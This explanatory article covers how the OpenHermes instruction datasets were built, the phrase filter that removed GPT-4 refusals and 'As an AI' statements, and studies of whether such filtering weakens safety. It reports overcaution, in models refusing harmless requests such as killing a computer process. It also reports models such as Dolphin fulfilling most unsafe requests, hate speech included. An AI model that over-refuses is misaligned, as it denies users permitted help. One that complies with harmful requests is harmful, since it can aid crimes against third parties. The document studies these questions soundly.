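# Teknium's OpenHermes datasets and the filtering of refusals from synthetic training data

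## How Teknium built the OpenHermes datasets

OpenHermes is a series of datasets, and of language models trained on them, that a developer known as Teknium published in 2023 and early 2024. The datasets pair instructions with answers, most of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and are used to train a raw language model to act as an assistant that does what a user asks. While assembling the first dataset, Teknium deleted examples in which the answer refused a request, carried a disclaimer or contained an "As an AI" statement. People disagree about whether this removed little more than stock phrases or also removed safety training.

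Teknium co-founded Nous Research, which publishes open models under the name Hermes. The company now also has a commercial Hermes agent, as Dina reported in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (2026). Teknium built or curated much of the training data for the early Hermes models and is the first author of the technical report on Hermes 3, a later model in the series.

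### Base models and borrowed answers

A base model only continues text. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) points out that one such model may learn to write news articles, 1990s web code and forum posts, which makes it hard for an ordinary user to control. If a user asks what to see in San Francisco, a base model might answer, or it might add five more questions of the same kind, since either could plausibly come next on a web page. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer narrows this range of behavior by collecting example requests, pairing each with the answer the model should give, and training the model further on the pairs.

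Writing good answers by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers in 2023 had a stronger model write them. The result is synthetic data. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *JetMoE*, describe the procedure in two steps. The developer first gives a teacher model a set of prompts x and collects its answers y. Training then adjusts the student model π to make this sum, taken over all the pairs, as large as possible:

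Σ log π(y | x)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. An answer is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so each term is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The sum doesn't distinguish substance from manner, so a token in a correct chemical formula counts the same as a token in "I'm sorry, but". If y is a refusal, training makes a refusal to x more probable, and with enough similar pairs the student will tend to refuse requests that merely look like x.

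In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured how closely models trained on ChatGPT's output copy its style. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, including conversations users had posted on the website ShareGPT. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after training on the most data. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it gave a list 83% of the time. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The imitators also produced less toxic text as the training data grew, which Gudibande and colleagues attribute to the models learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. They measured toxicity rather than refusals, so this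 is indirect evidence that refusals carry over, though the training formula gives good reason to expect it.

Less visible tendencies can also pass to a student model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a model to avoid harming people when that conflicts with an operational goal, and another copy to accept the harm. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers. The resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals. A small student trained on the harm-avoiding copy's answers avoided the harmful option in 59% of test scenarios, compared with 31% for the same student trained on the other copy's answers.

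The effect was much weaker with a second family of teachers, and the students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with plainly harmful requests. That last result offers limited reassurance, because the two teachers hardly differed on such requests to begin with. Nobody has run this experiment on the OpenHermes data, and GPT-4 is a different kind of teacher from two models deliberately made to behave differently. Still, deleting every refusal from a dataset may leave some effects of GPT-4's safety training in the remaining answers.

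### From GPTeacher to a million entries

Teknium was generating this kind of data within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates his GPTeacher repository to 2 April. The repository holds separate GPT-4-written sets for general instructions, role-play, code and tool use. According to SourcePulse's *GPTeacher*, their prompts resemble those of Stanford Alpaca, an earlier project that fine-tuned a LLaMA model on an OpenAI model's answers. The general set includes logic puzzles and step-by-step reasoning.

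Nous Research used GPTeacher as part of the training data for Nous-Hermes, which it fine-tuned first from Meta's original LLaMA and then, with the same data, from Llama 2. According to the model card (the documentation page published with a model) for *Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b*, the data contained over 300,000 instructions, and almost all of the text was GPT-4 output. Teknium and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who goes by Emozilla, led the curation and fine-tuning. Two of the datasets used to train the public model, Nous Instruct and PDACTL, stayed private.

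OpenHermes removed that obstacle. The card, Teknium's *OpenHermes-13B*, describes the mix as that of Nous-Hermes without the two private sets, and puts it at 242,000 entries from these public sources:

- GPTeacher, by Teknium himself: the general and code sets and two versions of the role-play set
- WizardLM's first 70,000-example set, by the WizardLM team (nlpxucan), whose "Evol-Instruct" method has a model rewrite simple instructions into harder ones
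- Airoboros GPT-4, version 1.0, by Jon Durbin
- the "domain expert" datasets of the Camel-AI team
- CodeAlpaca, by Sahil2801
- GPT4-LLM and Unnatural Instructions, which Teknium credits to Microsoft

The difference between the two totals suggests that the private sets had 60,000 entries or more, about a fifth of Nous-Hermes. This is a rough estimate because the larger total is only a lower bound and the filtering may have changed between the builds.

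The next two versions were much larger and used a different base model, Mistral 7B. Teknium's *OpenHermes 2* lists 900,000 entries, again mostly from GPT-4. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, dates the release of OpenHermes 2 to 16 October 2023 and that of OpenHermes 2.5 to 2 November, and says the later version added about 100,000 code instructions. Teknium's *OpenHermes 2.5* card lists 1,000,000 entries in total, of which an estimated 7 to 14% were code.

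Neither card lists the sources, but Shen and colleagues do so for 2.5. SlimOrca is by far the largest, supplying 550,000 of the million examples. The dataset also includes GPTeacher, the Camel-AI sets and the GPT4-LLM data from the first build, along with newer or larger versions of Airoboros and Evol-Instruct. Specialised sets cover mathematics (MetaMath), medicine (Medical Tasks) and programming (Glaive Code Assistant). Other entries are records of people talking to GPT-4, taken from ShareGPT and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Unlike the rest, these last two sources contain prompts from the public, who ask for all sorts of things, and GPT-4 would have refused some of those requests.

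### One format for many sources

The source datasets came from many authors and in many layouts. Nous-Hermes had used the Alpaca layout, which puts the request under the heading "Instruction" and the answer under "Response", with an optional slot for extra context. This suits a single question and answer but is awkward for a long conversation. For OpenHermes 2 and 2.5, Teknium first converted everything to the ShareGPT format, which stores each example as a list of turns labelled by speaker. Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool, then converted the lists into ChatML, the text format that the model reads in training. ChatML marks the start and end of every turn and labels it as system, user or assistant.

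The main benefit of ChatML is its system role, which holds the system prompt, the instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. Teknium trained OpenHermes 2 to keep following these instructions over many turns. ChatML also let people reuse software written for OpenAI's service.

Both cards illustrate the format with the same short conversation. The system turn describes the model as "Hermes 2", a conscious, superintelligent AI that has emotions and was developed by Teknium to help with any request. The user says hello and asks who it is. The assistant replies with a friendly greeting that repeats the name, the maker and the claim to be conscious. Assistants of the time commonly answered such questions with an "As an AI" statement denying any feelings. The example shows the sort of behaviour Teknium wanted a system prompt to be able to produce, though a single example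 is not a test.

### The reported results

Teknium published benchmark scores with each model. The GPT4All score is an average over seven tests of common sense, science and reading. BigBench here means a set of reasoning tasks, and AGIEval consists of exam questions, many from American law-school and college admission tests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. HumanEval measures how often a model writes a short program that works on the first attempt.

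| Benchmark | Nous-Hermes 13B | OpenHermes 13B | OpenHermes 2 (7B) | OpenHermes 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4All | 70.00 | 70.36 | 72.68 | 73.12 |
| BigBench | 36.57 | 36.75 | 42.3 | 40.96 |
| AGIEval | 37.20 | 35.56 | 39.77 | 43.07 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.38 | 46.01 | 50.92 | 53.04 |
| HumanEval | – | – | 43 | 50.7 |

These are results of 2023, from models that were small even then.

Dropping the private data made little difference on the three benchmarks in the OpenHermes-13B card. The standard errors listed for individual tasks imply a standard error of roughly half a point for the GPT4All and BigBench averages and one point for AGIEval. The gains of 0.36 on GPT4All and 0.18 on BigBench are therefore too small to be meaningful, and the loss of 1.64 on AGIEval is only weak evidence of a change. The fall of more than four points on TruthfulQA, which Teknium reported only later, in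 the OpenHermes 2 card, looks more like a real change, but it is unknown whether the missing private data caused it.

The base model seems to have mattered more. *OpenHermes-7B* reports that a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on the same 242,000 entries reached only 26.83 on AGIEval, almost nine points below the 13B version. The training method also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap. The jump from OpenHermes to OpenHermes 2 is similarly hard to attribute to one cause, because the data nearly quadrupled and the base model changed at the same time.

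OpenHermes 2 and 2.5 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model and differ mainly in the extra code in 2.5's data. HumanEval rose from 43% to 50.7%, as one would expect. Teknium found it more interesting that AGIEval, TruthfulQA and GPT4All rose too, while BigBench fell by 1.34 points. He had set out to make a coding model but accepted somewhat weaker coding performance in exchange for the broader gains. However, this was a single training run, and no comparison run added 100,000 examples of something other than code. Glaive, the company that ran the HumanEval tests, had also sponsored the work and made one of the code datasets.

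These comparisons can't show what the filtering did, because both models in each one were trained on filtered data. Nous Research was already advertising Nous-Hermes as free of OpenAI's "censorship mechanisms", and Teknium described the filtering for both OpenHermes 2 and 2.5 as extensive. To isolate the effect, someone would have to train the same base model on the same mix with the deleted examples put back, and no such run appears in the cards.

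### Release and later use

For some months people could download the OpenHermes 2.5 model but not the compiled data it was trained on. Willison (2024), in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, noted the release of the full set on 1 February 2024 and described it as a 2-gigabyte file with over a million examples, some of them multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, which was a concern for all open datasets of this kind.

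Other developers soon began using the data. The model in *MAmmoTH2* (2024), built for reasoning in mathematics and science, was trained on it as additional instruction data. Its developers first removed the TheoremQA questions that one of the component datasets contained, because they wanted to test the model on them.

A year later, OpenHermes 2.5 was no longer enough on its own. The small base model in *SmolLM2* (2025) beat other base models of its size, but after fine-tuning on OpenHermes 2.5 it scored below the instruction-tuned versions of those models. Its developers made a new dataset, SmolTalk, and included 100,000 randomly chosen OpenHermes examples because they improved scores on a knowledge test.

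Shen and colleagues used OpenHermes earlier, in the last phase of JetMoE's pretraining, as part of a group of instruction datasets that made up 7.3% of the text in that phase. The JetMoE base model was therefore trained on filtered GPT-4 answers before fine-tuning began, so Teknium's choices about what to delete affect any model built on it, even if the developer never uses OpenHermes directly.

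## What the filter removed: refusals, disclaimers and "As an AI" statements

Most of what is publicly known about the filter comes from one sentence on the model cards for the 7B and 13B versions of OpenHermes, where Teknium wrote that he had removed "OpenAI refusals, disclaimers, and 'As an AI' type examples and more". The cards don't list the filtered phrases, give the number of deleted entries, describe the method or explain what "and more" covers. The word "examples" suggests that he deleted whole request-and-answer pairs instead of cutting sentences from the answers, though for disclaimers the wording could mean either.

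Even less is known about the filtering of the larger dataset, OpenHermes 2.5. Teknium called it extensive but gave no details, so he may have applied the same rules, stricter ones or looser ones. In *OpenHermes Dataset Cleaning*, a thread on the page of a later Hermes model, a user named ashologn asked for a brief description of the cleaning steps. Teknium closed the thread, which contains no written reply. The released data holds only the entries that survived, so it doesn't show on its own which rules he used. Comparing it with the public source datasets could show which entries are missing, but these would include entries that Teknium dropped for other reasons, such as duplicates.

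The cards also give no reason for the filter, but documents about related models suggest that it was meant to make the models more appealing by reducing restrictions, and to improve data quality. On the card for Nous-Hermes, Nous Research listed the lack of OpenAI "censorship mechanisms" as a strength, alongside long responses and fewer hallucinations, and promised new filtering techniques to remove lower-quality data.

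Both motives appear again in 2024. In the Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues list the "removal of refusals and improperly formatted responses" among their quality filters, along with length limits and the deletion of conversations with empty turns. They also argue that guardrails belong in the systems built around a model, and that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier*, which announced Hermes 3, criticizes many models for refusing simple questions and imposing an authority's morality. It's a reasonable guess that Teknium already thought this way when he filtered OpenHermes a year earlier, but the cards don't confirm it.

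### Four kinds of text

The sentence on the cards groups together texts that serve different purposes:

- A policy refusal declines a request that the model could carry out, because a rule forbids it. A request for shoplifting tips might get one.
- An inability refusal declines because the model lacks something the task needs, such as live weather data or a body.
- A disclaimer adds a warning to an answer that still does what the user asked, such as advice to see a doctor after a full explanation of a drug's side effects.
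- A self-description tells the user what the model is, often by way of an "As an AI" statement that denies feelings or opinions.

One answer can contain several of these. For example, a model might write that, as an AI, it can't give medical advice, and then explain a drug's side effects anyway. The opening describes the model and sounds like a refusal, but the user gets a complete answer.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, worked out the difference between policy and inability in much more detail. Their taxonomy has 16 categories, most of which fall under two headings. "Should not" refusals rest on the developer's instructions, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, or sexual and offensive content. "Cannot" refusals cover tasks in the wrong medium (a text model asked for a picture), tasks beyond the model's skill, events after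 its training, facts that nobody knows, facts missing from its training data, and details the user left out. This heading also includes questions about the model's own tastes and requests that rest on a false premise.

The "cannot" heading is therefore very broad. For example, if a user asks who the Pope of Maxvorstadt is and the model replies that there is no such Pope, the reply is classed as a refusal, though most people would call it a correct answer. A curator who deleted everything under the heading would delete many replies in which a model is accurate about its own knowledge.

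The illustrations also show that the phrase "As an AI" is a poor sign of a policy refusal. It appears in two of the 16 examples of "cannot" refusals, one about drawing a cat and the other about a favourite colour, but in none of the policy refusals, which are mostly short sentences such as "I can't help with that." However, von Recum and colleagues chose these examples to explain their categories, so the examples don't show how often GPT-4 used the phrase in 2023.

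Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public training datasets. They started from a few known refusals, searched for answers with similar meanings, and had a language model check the candidates. GPT-4o proposed categories for each refusal, and one of eight people corrected them. More than half of the refusals came from a collection of the public's conversations with chatbots. Another 1,315 came from OpenOrca, the source of the SlimOrca data that makes up over half of OpenHermes 2.5, and 884 came from ShareGPT conversations. Refusals were therefore present in the kind of data Teknium used, but these counts aren't rates, because the search wasn't meant to find every refusal.

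None of the collected refusals concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the OpenHermes sources were similar, the filter had few or no such refusals to delete.

Sorting refusals by reason is hard even for people. Four annotators independently labelled 501 of the collected refusals, and all four chose the same category in only 27% of cases. In 10%, they chose four or more different categories between them. Many models had refused in one short sentence without explaining why, so the annotators had to infer the reason from the request. Some requests also gave a model two reasons to refuse. For example, a text model asked for a pornographic picture can't draw it and wouldn't be allowed to. The figures probably overstate the difficulty for ordinary data, since von Recum and colleagues deliberately picked unusual cases. Some of the disagreement was also between similar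 "cannot" categories, such as a fact missing from the training data and an event after training, and that distinction matters little for a safety filter.

### How a phrase filter decides

A phrase filter is the simplest way to remove such text. The curator lists telltale phrases, and a program searches every answer for them, usually ignoring capitalization. If an answer contains any of them, the program deletes the whole entry, including the request. The program only compares characters, so it can't distinguish a phrase that opens a refusal from the same phrase in a quotation. Teknium didn't say that he used a phrase filter, but he described a class of examples by a quoted phrase, which suggests that he did.

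The table shows the results of filtering six invented examples on a single phrase, "As an AI". In this example, the curator wants to delete every refusal and self-description while keeping all answers that do the task.

| Invented example | Contains the phrase? | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for pruning roses, after a stock opening with "As an AI" | Yes | Deleted | Wrongly deleted |
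| "As an AI, I can't check today's weather" | Yes | Deleted | Correct |
| "As an AI, I don't have feelings", in answer to a question about loneliness | Yes | Deleted | Correct |
| Refusal to help forge a passport, with "As an AI" | Yes | Deleted | Correct |
| Refusal to help forge a passport, without the phrase | No | Kept | Missed |
| Short story in which a robot says "As an AI, I dream of rain" | Yes | Deleted | Wrongly deleted |

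The filter deletes five of the six examples. Three of the five deletions are correct, so its precision is 60%. It deletes three of the four examples the curator wanted to remove, so its recall is 75%. These percentages depend entirely on the choice of examples and are not estimates for OpenHermes.

If the curator only wants to remove boilerplate, all five deletions are mistakes. The only boilerplate is the opening sentence of the rose-pruning answer, and the right fix is to cut that sentence and keep the instructions. The same filter can look fairly accurate or useless depending on its purpose, which is one reason it matters that the cards don't include it.

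The filter missed the passport refusal, so the student model still learns from it. A short phrase list may remove one style of refusal more thoroughly than it removes refusals in general.

A longer list misses fewer refusals but wrongly deletes more entries. If the curator adds common apologies, the filter catches the second passport refusal, but it may also delete a customer-service letter that the user asked for. Role-play data, which is common in OpenHermes, is especially likely to be deleted by mistake because the characters speak in the first person and some of them are robots. If the program deletes whole entries, one stock sentence in the tenth answer of a long conversation removes the other nine answers too. No list will catch every polite evasion. When von Recum and colleagues made artificial refusals to train a classifier, they included versions that gently decline without saying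 no and offer something else.

A classifier of this kind judges an answer by its meaning, so it can in principle tell a story about a robot from a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues built two, and the better one agreed with the majority of human annotators on the reason for a refusal 52% of the time, about as often as the best language model they tried in 2024. Guessing would have agreed about 8% of the time. Detecting a refusal is easier than identifying the reason for it, so the 52% doesn't measure how accurate a refusal filter would be.

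Curators can also try to delete the examples that most influence an unwanted behaviour, regardless of their wording. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on a broad behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. This often worked no better than removing documents at random. The experiments didn't involve phrase filters, and refusing may be a narrower behaviour than those tested, but the results suggest that a more sophisticated filter isn't automatically more effective.

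### Similar filters in other datasets

Others also filtered their data this way. In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023) used ChatGPT to write questions and answers on 45 school and university subjects. They then deleted answers containing strings like "As an AI", which removed 1 to 2% of the samples. They describe the deleted samples as containing "illegal or unhelpful text", which is the same mixture of policy refusals and everything else. Questions drawn from course catalogues should rarely call for a policy refusal, so most of the deleted samples were probably unhelpful rather than illegal.

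The phrase filter was a minor step in the cleaning. By comparison, a separate check of whether each question matched passages from Wikipedia removed 40 to 50% of their data.

If Teknium's filter removed the same 1 to 2%, he would have deleted roughly 2,400 to 4,900 entries to leave the 242,000 in OpenHermes. The real number could be well outside this range, because his sources included role-play and many other kinds of request, and he may have used a longer list.

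The filter behind UltraChat 200k was narrower. UltraChat is a set of 1.4 million dialogues written by ChatGPT, and the 200k version is a cleaned selection. According to Shen and colleagues, its makers removed dialogues in which the assistant "inappropriately claims to lack emotions or opinions". This criterion covers how the assistant describes itself, not policy refusals. The word "inappropriately" also implies that some denials are appropriate, for instance when a user sincerely asks whether the model has feelings, but it would be hard to make that distinction with a phrase filter. Shen and colleagues used the selection when they fine-tuned the chat version of their JetMoE model.

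Other curators removed refusals on purpose to set their models apart from commercial ones, which made real refusals harder to collect, according to von Recum and colleagues. Nous Research continued the practice. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* that they kept a significant portion of the Hermes 3 dataset, from which they had already removed refusals.

Some users looked for models without such text. In *Does it say "as an AI"?*, jackboot asked the developers of another model whether they had filtered the phrase from their data, and called the behaviour "very jarring and off putting". When the developers asked for details, jackboot asked whether the model was full of refusals and disclaimers and whether it was censored for safety. jackboot also asked whether it would help "steal" an egg from a chicken or kill a process (stop a computer program). Both requests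 are harmless despite the alarming words, so a model that declines them is over-refusing.

The complaint grouped refusals, disclaimers and "as an AI" statements together, as the OpenHermes card does, and the developers' reply partly separated them. The developers hadn't intentionally included any "as an AI" text in the tuning data, but they thought the model might still have the same safety alignment as the Llama model and Orca data it was built on.

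### A different self-description

After a curator deletes the denials of feeling, something else has to determine how the model describes itself, and in OpenHermes 2.5 the system prompt can do this. The sample "Hermes 2" prompt describes the model as conscious and as having "deep, profound thoughts and qualia" (the felt qualities of experience). Teknium used this prompt for a sample conversation about the nature of Hermes' consciousness, but he called it just an example and invited users to write their own. Another sample prompt tells the model to play a character from the anime *Fullmetal Alchemist* who knows nothing of the real world.

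In its sample greeting, OpenHermes 2.5 still calls itself an artificial intelligence, but it claims to be conscious instead of denying that it has feelings. Neither claim is good evidence about what the model experiences, if anything, because GPT-4 learned its denials in OpenAI's training and OpenHermes was repeating words from its prompt. It's also unclear how much the filter contributed, since a model trained on the unfiltered data might have followed the same prompt.

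Later Hermes models rely on the system prompt even more. In the Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues write that the models try to adopt the world view in their system prompt. With an empty system prompt, the largest version doesn't always behave like a helpful assistant.

The Hermes 4 report criticises other companies' models for "policy rigidity". Given plainly fictional prompts, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers stressing that they were AIs, while Hermes 4 tended to answer in character. Teknium and colleagues also changed the label on the model's own turns from "assistant" to "me", which, with a suitable system prompt, led Hermes 4 to write in a more personal voice with fewer disclaimers about itself. They based these comparisons on reading sample conversations and gave no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

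## The case that only boilerplate is lost, and the objections

Developers have used model cards, blog posts and forum replies to defend filtering out refusals, but rarely at length. Their remarks and users' complaints suggest an argument with three premises. This is a reconstruction, and no one cited for one premise is on record as holding all three.

1. The deleted entries teach a model how to word a refusal, not how to judge which requests are dangerous.
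2. Deleting refusals is different from training a model to do harm.
3. Limits belong with whoever deploys the model, who can set them through system prompts and outside filters.

Only the premise about wording supports the claim that nothing but boilerplate is lost. The other two premises are reasons to accept the filter even if the model loses more.

### Do refusals teach wording or judgement?

Users had good reason to find the refusals of 2023 irritating. jackboot, who disliked the phrase "as an AI", also worried that a model might refuse to kill a computer process, and some models did. In *Mistral 7B*, the paper that introduced OpenHermes 2's base model, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat how to kill a Linux process. With Meta's system prompt, it replied that terminating processes is "not appropriate or ethical". Without the prompt, it answered correctly,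 so its training was not the only cause of the refusal.

Other complaints were about policy as much as wording. In *Thanks. Way too aligned, censored, and moralizing for me though*, a user objected that a model from the company Abacus.AI wouldn't write an erotic story or list curse words. Rephrasing the refusals wouldn't have satisfied this user.

At least one source of OpenHermes, the WizardLM data, contained refusals that were mistakes. Eric Hartford, who develops the Dolphin models and also filters refusals from his training data, quotes one in *Uncensored Models*. The user pretends to be a spy and asks for help hiding "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The answer begins "As an AI assistant" and declines to help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage". A model trained on this entry would learn to refuse word puzzles, so deleting it does no harm.

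But Hartford writes that a model trained on refusals learns how to refuse, how to word the refusal and "under what circumstances to refuse", and he calls the result alignment. Fine-tuning pairs each answer with a request, so even a refusal made up entirely of stock phrases carries information about which requests to decline.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how much the stock sentence matters. They took 256 examples from an existing safety dataset and rearranged each answer into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", followed by an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They made three versions of the data, with only the stock sentence, only the explanation, or both. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned four base models on each mixture.

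Kim and Kim measured how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests and with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" For the harmless requests, they counted a partial or evasive answer as a refusal. The table shows the compliance rates for Mistral 7B (version 0.3), the closest of the four models to OpenHermes 2's base model.

| Safety answers used in training | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest-Safe | Harmless: OKTest |
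|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 5% | 1% | 56% | 53% |
| Explanation only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Both | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |

Training on explanations alone greatly reduced over-refusal in all four base models. Their compliance with harmful requests rose slightly on some tests but stayed at 6% or below. On harder tests that include disguised harmful requests, Mistral complied 15% of the time after training on explanations alone and 16% after training on both the explanations and the stock sentence. The stock sentence therefore seems unnecessary as long as the explanation stays.

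The stock sentence also seems to tie refusals to superficial features of a request. Kim and Kim added the sentence back to the explanation-only data only where the request contained the word "shoot", which was about 51 of the 256 answers. Llama's compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance hardly changed for questions about drugs, killing or stealing, but it also fell for questions about money, which the word "shoot" doesn't explain.

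Even a harmless opening had a similar effect. When Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" before the explanations, Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one stock sentence raised compliance from 39% to 55%, so repetition accounts for part of the problem.

These findings support the complaints about boilerplate, but not the deletion of whole entries. The models trained only on stock sentences still refused at least 95% of the plainly harmful requests, which means they learned something from those sentences about when to refuse. They did worse on the disguised requests, where Mistral complied 27% of the time, so models seem to have learned more from the explanations.

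Teknium's filter appears to have deleted entire examples, including any explanations. Kim and Kim searched the safety dataset for refusal phrases and found that 1,922 of its 2,163 answers opened with one and then gave an explanation. A filter using a similar list of phrases would delete about 89% of the dataset. Cutting only the opening sentences would remove the boilerplate and keep the explanations, which did most to help the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

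Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), who developed the safety dataset, trained a model with no safety examples, which Kim and Kim did not do. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions and then tested it on malicious ones. Of the first 50 answers, 44 were unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples to the training data made the answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful without a measurable loss of general ability. With 2,000, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless test questions.

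It's hard to know whether Teknium deleted enough refusals to matter. A hundred safety examples in 20,000 is 0.5%, which would be about 1,200 entries in the first OpenHermes dataset. If the filter removed 1 to 2% of the data, as a similar filter did elsewhere, refusals of dangerous requests would have to make up a quarter to a half of the deleted entries to reach 1,200. This seems high for a dataset made up largely of science questions, code and role-play. OpenHermes 2.5 probably contained more of these refusals before filtering because it included ShareGPT conversations. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails, and that one of them, Vicuna, refuses to explain how to kill someone.

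### Leaving out refusals without adding harmful answers

The premise about harm comes from Hartford. On the model card for *Dolphin-2.2.1-mistral-7b*, he calls the model uncensored and warns that it will comply with any request, "even unethical ones". In the thread *Model is not uncensored*, a user complained that it had refused to explain how to make crystal meth.

Hartford replied that the word only means "there's no refusals in the instruct dataset". He said he was training the model to be neither censored nor uncensored. Training it to be uncensored would have required giving it many examples of unethical answers, "a step I am unwilling to take", but he told the user to feel free to do so.

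He attributed the refusal to the base model, which he said has biases and beliefs that he can't undo. This is plausible. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base models it tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, while both kinds refused 3% of harmless ones. This suggests that a model can decline a drug request without having seen any refusals in fine-tuning. However, the user in the thread said that the raw Mistral model would complete anything.

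Refusals left in the fine-tuning data could also explain the answer. Dolphin told the user not to try to make drugs, called it illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for addiction. It didn't apologize or describe itself as an AI. The answer looks just like the explanation-only refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment, and a filter that searches for stock phrases would probably miss training examples written this way.

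In any case, one refusal is weak evidence of a model's overall behaviour. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics. An answer counted as fulfilling a request if it gave substantial help, even with a disclaimer. Dolphin 2.2.1 fulfilled more than 90%, one of the two highest rates, while GPT-4o fulfilled 30% and Llama 2 70B Chat 12%. The system prompt described Dolphin only as a helpful AI assistant, so it didn't push the model towards harmful answers.

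The topics of these requests range from legal advice, which most of the models were willing to give, to sexual crimes, so a rate of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten answers were dangerous. But Dolphin fulfilled more than half of the requests for hate speech, including threats and libel.

Hartford's distinction therefore describes the training data accurately but predicts the model's behavior poorly. A model that learns to carry out thousands of harmless requests will tend to carry out harmful ones too, unless its training teaches it to treat them differently. The LLaMA model that gave 44 unsafe answers out of 50 had learned from general-purpose instructions, not from a collection of harmful answers. The distinction still matters for judging what a developer intended, and a model trained on harmful answers might be worse in ways that this benchmark doesn't measure.

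A phrase filter can also delete some examples of harmful compliance. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that labels an answer a refusal if it contains words such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "illegal". It caught about 75% of the answers that people had labelled refusals, but also flagged 34% of the answers that complied with unsafe requests. Many of these probably combined the help with a warning. If the OpenHermes sources contained answers like that, a filter aimed at disclaimers would have removed some of them.

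### Removing safety or never adding it

The other model that fulfilled more than 90% of the requests was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which Xie and colleagues ran without a safety prompt. Mistral AI didn't market it as uncensored. Its model card, *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, describes it as a quick demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune, and states that it has no moderation mechanisms. The base model has none either, according to *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1*. So a model can lack refusals because nobody trained it to refuse.

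Leaving refusals out of the training data is different from removing safety from a model. Removing safety means taking a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and training it further to weaken this behaviour. With OpenHermes 2 and 2.5, Teknium started from a base model and never added the behaviour. He deleted GPT-4's refusals from a dataset, but GPT-4 didn't change, and Mistral 7B had no safety training to lose. Hartford also trained Dolphin from the base model, after trying the instruct version and disliking the result.

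If base models already refuse some harmful requests, fine-tuning them only on helpful answers might lower their refusal rate, which would remove some safety rather than only failing to add it. Giving the same harmful requests to Mistral 7B before and after fine-tuning on OpenHermes would test this, but the SORRY-Bench results don't include that comparison.

Whether a developer removed the refusals or never added them makes no difference to a person who wants help with a crime, but it does affect how much of a model's behaviour to blame on the filter. Mistral AI's model was about as compliant as Dolphin, although Mistral AI didn't advertise any filtering, so Dolphin might have been almost as compliant if it had been trained on unfiltered data. This is weak evidence, because Mistral AI didn't name the public datasets it used or say whether it had filtered them. Both models also scored close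 to the maximum, where any effect of the filter would be hard to see.

### Leaving the limits to the deployer

The premise about deployment allows the model itself to have few limits. Teknium and colleagues describe Hermes 3 as "neutrally-aligned". Its training data strongly encourages it to follow instructions "exactly and neutrally", whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. They argue that a language model has very limited direct agency, and that people give it agency through the systems they build around it. They therefore want guardrails in those systems and not in the model, where they say guardrails can amount to a "lobotomization of potential lines of thinking".

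This reasoning works best for actions such as sending emails or running code, because the surrounding software decides what the model can do. It is less convincing when the text itself is the problem, since instructions for a crime can be useful to a criminal even if the model cannot take actions itself.

Hartford takes a similar view of public services. He thinks that popular chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and Dolphin's card advises deployers to add their own "alignment layer" before offering the model as a service. He gives several reasons for leaving refusals out of the model itself:

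- Novelists need to write about murderers, and wanting to know how a bomb works is different from building one.
- Countries, religions and political groups have different values, and OpenAI's have no special claim to be the right ones.
- The owner of a computer should decide what it does, as with a car or a knife.
- Developers need a model without built-in limits if they want to add their own, which he calls "composable alignment".

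The point about different values supports letting people choose their own refusals, so it justifies deleting OpenAI's only as a first step. The comparison with a knife is strongest when the owner bears the risk. If the likely victim is someone else, other people also have an interest in what the model will do, although Hartford says that users are responsible for how they use its answers.

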